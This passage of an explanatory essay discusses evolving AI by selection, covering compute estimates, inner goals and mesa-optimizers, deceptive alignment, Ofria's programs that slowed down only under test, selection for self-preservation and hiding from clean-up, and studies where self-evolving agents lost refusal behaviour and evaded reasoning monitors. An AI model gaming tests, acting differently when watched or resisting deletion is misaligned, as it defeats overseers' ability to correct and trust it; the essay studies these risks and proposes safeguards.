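| Cotra's anchor with Erdil's largest selection correction | 10^47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 |
| Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 10^60 |

### What could make it cheaper or more expensive

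Engineers wouldn't have to copy nature's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Natural selection also favours intelligence only when the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as needing more food and growing more slowly. An engineer could select for intelligence directly with a series of gradually harder tests, and could test a simulated brain without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say that, as far as anyone knows, this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring 10^41 FLOP down to the size of today's largest known training run.

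Some of these savings may be hard to get. Selecting directly for intelligence assumes that the ancestors of an intelligent system already score well on intelligence tests. On a deceptive landscape they don't, and in the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than assigning random scores. Any fixed series of tests also encourages fitness gaming. And each round of selection provides little information, however well the tests are designed.

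Starting from a pretrained language model saves far more computation, as the tuning experiments with 30 noisy copies showed, but such a search no longer repeats what natural selection did.

Simulating the environment could increase the computation needed. Animals evolved in a physical world that nobody had to simulate, and a comment on *I’m looking for estimates of the total compute available to evolution* says that trying out brains in the real world is the most demanding part. The table's figure of 10^60 FLOP comes from a critic of Cotra's report, who estimated the computation needed to simulate the Earth in molecular detail. Robots could evolve in the real world instead of a simulation, but they would have to live in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think repeating important parts of evolution might then take millions of years.

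The environment probably doesn't need to copy nature in detail. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. But nobody knows how simple such an environment can be. In a world with a few predictable dangers, creatures can do well with a few fixed reactions, so selection doesn't favour greater intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, and gave up because any answer would have been speculation.

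### AI-generating algorithms

The most developed case for a route of this kind is in *AI-GAs*, where the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposes an *AI-generating algorithm* that would start simple and learn by itself how to produce general AI. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Clune says an AI-generating algorithm needs to search for network architectures, search for learning algorithms, and generate suitable learning environments. The searches can use gradient descent as well as evolution, so the proposal is broader than evolutionary search.

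Clune's main evidence is the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to write computer vision programs by hand. Then they designed visual features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too, and worked better. Automated searches also began to find network architectures that outperformed the best human designs on standard image tests. Clune expects this trend to continue until search also produces the learning algorithms and environments. He adds that simple methods that can use ever more computing power have tended to outperform others in the long run.

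Clune also describes this as the only approach we can be certain will work, because it already has on Earth. The selection effect weakens that claim, because our existence proves only that a simple process can produce general intelligence, not that it usually does or that it would with the resources of one planet. Clune says that natural evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that shortcuts remain an open question.

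He considered generating environments the least understood part of the plan. In 2019 he and three colleagues published a first step, a system called POET that evolved obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers. When a walker did well on its course, POET made altered versions of the course and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard. It also tried walkers on each other's courses, and skills learned on one course sometimes solved another that direct training could not. POET is an example of *open-ended* search, which aims to keep producing new problems and solutions instead of reaching one fixed target.

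POET's environments were variations on rough ground, which can teach a walker to cross gaps and stumps but don't reward it for learning language. More recent work uses language models, for instance to write competing programs in Core War or to let coding agents rewrite themselves. These searches cover a wider range of behaviour, but they do so by starting with the knowledge in a pretrained model.

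### What the success of gradient training changes

The most capable AI systems have come from gradient descent on enormous amounts of human-produced text, images and other data, usually followed by further training. Clune thought it more likely than not that AI-generating algorithms would reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain. The evidence since then points the other way. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, attributes the progress since 2020 to more computation and to better training algorithms, which made each operation about three times as productive every year, compared with the 30% or so a year that Cotra had expected. Those algorithmic gains came from improving gradient training, so there is no reason to assume that the computation needed to repeat evolution fell at the same rate.

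This history shows that building capable AI does not require as much computation as evolution performed. Systems that write software and solve hard mathematical problems have needed less than a trillionth as much. That supports the engineering premise for many abilities that once seemed to require a human mind. It also makes the evolutionary argument less important for forecasting because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, people who can measure how fast AI is improving have less need for an estimate based on evolution.

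It doesn't show that evolution from scratch would fail, since nobody has tried it with anything close to 10^41 FLOP. It also doesn't refute Clune's wider claim that learned solutions replace designed ones. Large language models fit that trend because they learn grammar, facts and much of their problem-solving from data, although people still design most of their architecture and training methods.

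The success of language models also doesn't show whether intelligence was hard to evolve. The models are trained on text that records what people have already worked out, and human minds came from evolution. A model could learn from that text just as easily even if only one planet in 10^1000 ever produced people who could write it.

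## What an evolved system would want: selected behaviour and inner goals

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim, and many use contraception. An AI that engineers evolved might likewise have an *inner goal*, something the system itself pursues, that differs from the score they used to select it. The argument has four steps:

1. Selection acts on what candidates do in the settings where an evaluator scores them.
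2. Several inner goals can produce the same behaviour in those settings.
3. A high score therefore doesn't show which of these goals a candidate has.
4. In new settings, the goals may lead to different behaviour.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) develop this argument for any process that selects systems by their performance, including gradient descent. They distinguish having a goal from being useful. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer was looking for a way to do so. By their definition, a system has its own goal if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that do best by some criterion it contains. They call such a system a *mesa-optimizer* and the criterion its *mesa-objective*. An evolved system could instead be more like a plant, with fixed responses and no goal.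 Those responses might also fail in new settings, but the system would be less likely to pursue the wrong result skilfully.

One of their examples is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things behave identically in those mazes, but they go to different places in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

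Blind selection cannot favour either agent while all the doors are red. If a population is split evenly between the two goals and all members score the same, each goal has a 50% chance of taking over by drift. The odds change if one goal is easier to produce. Suppose mutation creates red-seeking agents three times as often as the other kind, perhaps because colour is easier to detect than shape, and whichever kind appears first takes over. Three runs in four then end with the wrong goal.

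Sometimes the environment contains the missing information, but selection can't use it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for light and has a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light both press as often as they can, so they earn the same score.

Selection may even favour the wrong goal because it takes less thought to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes exist, so a goal that mentioned genes would have had to be innate. Caring directly about food, sex and companionship spread their genes well enough until people could have sex without reproducing.

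### How this differs from fitness gaming

A system can evolve a wrong inner goal even when the fitness function is perfect, whereas in fitness gaming the unwanted behaviour earns a high score. Suppose engineers score a cleaning robot by how clean a room is, measured without error. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, the robot's goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. The easiest dust to collect in the test rooms is on the floor, so the robot cleans well. Later, in a home, it vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. The fitness function would give this a low score, but selection is already over, and a more accurate evaluator in the same test rooms wouldn't have helped because the robot cleaned well there.

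Selection can also favour candidates that behave differently in a test. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Charles Ofria's research on how self-copying programs evolve to withstand frequent mutations. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. To exclude such improvements, Ofria had his system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise.

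The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the test inputs in the same way as the normal ones. This helped, but some programs then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

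None of these programs intended to deceive. Mutation produced programs that responded to inputs in different ways, and the test deleted the fast ones unless they happened to be slow while being tested. The same could happen with AI if developers discard candidates that misbehave in a test while the rest of the fitness function rewards that misbehaviour. Candidates that misbehave only outside the test would then do best. A system that can plan might do this on purpose, performing well during selection so that it can pursue its own goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

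### What human evolution implies for trained AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases their core argument as the claim that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that evolution or training produced it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of food. A liking for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat healthily, but people later invented foods like Oreos. New technology turned a small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one.

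One objection is that most people still have children. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that the evolution of human intelligence was an enormous success in evolutionary terms, and that we find no ruins left by intelligent species that stopped reproducing. The missing ruins are weak evidence, since we know of no other species that reached human-level intelligence. The size of the human population is better evidence, but it may not be conclusive. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like, including sex without reproduction. They think people would also give up their genes for longer and healthier lives if they could.

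Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison. Evolution shaped how human brains learn, and each brain then learns from its own surroundings. People who grew up as hunter-gatherers and people who grow up with contraceptives therefore come from two different training runs, whereas the worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave badly on new inputs. In the discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, the researcher Steven Byrnes also describes evolution as mostly designing an algorithm for learning within a lifetime.

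The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly improve in many areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often point to the rapid rise of human technology. Pope explains that rise by how much faster brains learn than genes evolve. If a brain updates twice per second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die. Even if human culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

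According to Pope, AI developers could reproduce this only by creating an inner learning process whose goal doesn't mention human values, giving it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He thinks doing so would be absurd even for someone who cares only about capability. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* answers that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence. The same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases.

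Pope is right that we can't use contraception to estimate how often a trained system will pursue the wrong goal. But the four-step argument doesn't depend on the human example, because the maze example supports it without any biology. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests dogs as a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for, as AI developers do. Many breeds rarely attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. According to the essay, though, a superintelligent dog might not create a world that people want. Breeders lived with their dogs, so they could judge them in the setting that mattered, and the dogs were never cleverer than the breeders. AI developers may not have these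 advantages.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think this makes AI more dangerous. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is useful. The simpler way for natural selection to make people seem honest and friendly was to make them so. They argue that a model trained by gradient descent can store far more special cases, so it can imitate friendship convincingly without being friendly.

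If engineers really did evolve an AI, some of these differences would disappear:

| How AI training now differs from natural selection | What would happen if engineers evolved the AI |
|---|---|
| It calculates a correction for every weight | The difference would disappear, because selection uses only scores |
| It sets the weights directly, without a small genome | It would disappear if a short genome specified how the network grows, but not if mutation changed the weights |
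| It keeps what the system has learned | It would disappear if each candidate learned during its life and passed on only its genome |
| It uses text that describes human values | It would disappear if the search started from scratch, but not if it started from a language model |
| Developers choose the tasks and rewards | It would remain, unless candidates competed without a fitness function |

Clune's proposed AI-generating algorithm would search for learning algorithms and let each one learn, so it could come close to the arrangement Pope calls absurd. Pope's reasons for confidence in ordinary training wouldn't apply to it. The system would also start without human concepts, unlike a language model, which can describe what people want from it even if it doesn't share those aims. A dog's genome likewise contains no representation of what people want from a dog.

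By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, one possible advantage of a small genome is that it could favour real honesty over a long list of situations in which to lie. But they doubt that evolution would produce human values again, even if it restarted from something like a jellyfish.

### When candidates copy or edit themselves

If candidates copy themselves, those that leave the most copies spread, and the designer's score matters only if it affects how many copies they leave. Suppose one agent in 10,000 makes 1% more copies per round than the others. After 1,000 rounds, its descendants make up about two thirds of the population, even if they are worse at the task the designer cares about. Ofria faced this problem when he tried to hold copying rates constant. His test could delete programs, but copying in the normal environment still determined which survivors spread.

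An agent that edits its own code has more ways to spread. An edit that removes a limit on copying, or hides the agent from a clean-up program, becomes more common whether it began as a random error or as part of a plan. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent would have gained no advantage from a better way of copying itself, because fixed rules outside the agents determined which agents became parents.

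The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Boudry and Friederich examine this argument in *The Selfish Machine*. An essay also titled *The selfish machine* asks why an AI that didn't evolve by natural selection would want to dominate anyone, since intelligence alone doesn't determine goals.

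While people control the copying, selection favours whatever makes them keep a system, which might be usefulness or just a pleasing manner. Resisting deletion helps a system spread only if the resistance works. Once systems can obtain their own computing time and compete for it, there is much less reason to doubt that they would act to preserve themselves, because natural selection would then be shaping them. Even so, a system can spread widely without an inner goal, as a computer virus does.

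### Self-evolving agents that became less safe

Today's *self-evolving agents* improve while they work, by storing memories, creating tools, rewriting their instructions or retraining their own models. Most don't copy themselves, but a change that helps with one task can persist and affect later ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues, uses the term *misevolution* for cases where this causes harm.

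Their workflow experiment comes closest to evolutionary search. A program called AFlow spent 20 iterations improving how calls to a language model were arranged to solve programming problems, and the researchers kept the best arrangement. When they tested it with requests for harmful code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original one-step workflow to 5.6%, and the success rate of the attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

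The new workflow made three independent attempts and then combined them, favouring more detailed solutions. This is often sensible for ordinary programming, but in one case the workflow chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed text to simulate this. The search had scored only programming ability, so it did not penalise such choices.

In another experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the model's weights hadn't changed. This comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the change or whether any long block of coding advice would have had a similar effect.

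Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is at least partly fitness gaming, since the refund did earn a high rating, although it looks like a wrong inner goal.

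The results on tools are harder to interpret. Across eight language models and 25 test cases, agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time when they created a tool for a harmless task and then had a chance to reuse it in a riskier one. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that couldn't keep tools, so this may show only that language models often write insecure code.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household and tested their resistance to attacks every 20 steps. Although the agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, attacks became much more successful early on, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs, safety was still declining after 800 steps.

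*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-evolving agent with an identical one that couldn't update itself. The agents acted as personal assistants with access to 89 files of a fictional person's emails, finances, health records and other data. Each of 48 sequences had five tasks that encouraged the agent to improve, followed by five that tested its safety. The agent learned whether it had completed a task, but never whether it had acted safely. An agent might learn to include every relevant detail in its answers, then disclose access information to someone who didn't need it.

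With three recent models, self-evolution raised task completion in all but one comparison, but in every comparison the evolving agent had safety failures that its non-evolving counterpart avoided. Das and colleagues deliberately searched for such failures, however. They kept tests that the non-evolving agent passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that the evolving agent failed. The results show that useful updates can cause unsafe behaviour, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

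In all of these experiments except the one on tools, agents became less safe without any attacker tampering with their learning. This doesn't show that they acquired new inner goals, because a weakened habit of refusing, or a rule applied too widely, would explain the results just as well.

### What developers can do

Developers can score candidates in more settings to expose goals that lead to different behaviour there. If 1% of the mazes have blue doors, an agent that seeks red things loses about 1% of its score. By Kimura's formula, a single door-seeking mutant among 1,000 red-seekers then has a 2% chance of taking over, 20 times the chance of a mutant with no advantage. In a population of 50, its chance is about 3.1%, only 1.6 times that of a mutant with no advantage. A rare setting may therefore need a larger share of the score, or a separate test that every candidate must pass. But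 no set of tests can cover situations that nobody has thought of or that developers can't safely create, such as giving an AI real control over an army.

Inspecting a system's internals could in principle reveal the goal itself, though this is hard when the design is tangled. Das and colleagues had some success with a simpler method, monitoring the reasoning that agents write down before they act, which caught unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. This method depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the agent will do. If developers discard every candidate that the monitor flags, they repeat Ofria's mistake, because unsafe candidates whose reasoning looks harmless will survive. Using the monitor to stop an agent and investigate is safer than making it part of the fitness function.

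A third option is to require candidates to obey stated constraints, such as refusing harmful requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that selection has to include such constraints because safety training can reduce performance on reasoning tasks, so a search that rewards only performance can favour candidates that have lost that training's effects. The survey also warns that small losses of safety can accumulate until they cross a threshold and safety collapses, and that a defence designed for a single round of training gives only temporary protection if the agent keeps changing.

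Shao and colleagues tested several repairs after the damage had occurred. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training for one model that had trained itself raised its score on a safety test only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Explicit instructions to look for danger worked better against malicious software tools. They raised one model's refusal rate from 7% to 69%, but the model still accepted almost a third of the tools. Making safety a condition of survival throughout the search might work better, though it would secure only the behaviour that the tests measure.

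People who take part in selection can reject behaviour that no written rule covers, as dog breeders could. But they can't judge every candidate in a large search. Spending one minute on each of the 15,000 copies in a 500-step run of evolution strategies would take 250 hours. If people examine only the finalists, they see only the candidates that automatic scoring selected. People also reward what pleases them at the time, as the simulated customer did by giving the refund a high rating. They can still refuse to deploy a finalist or shut down a search, as long as the candidates can't copy themselves beyond human control.
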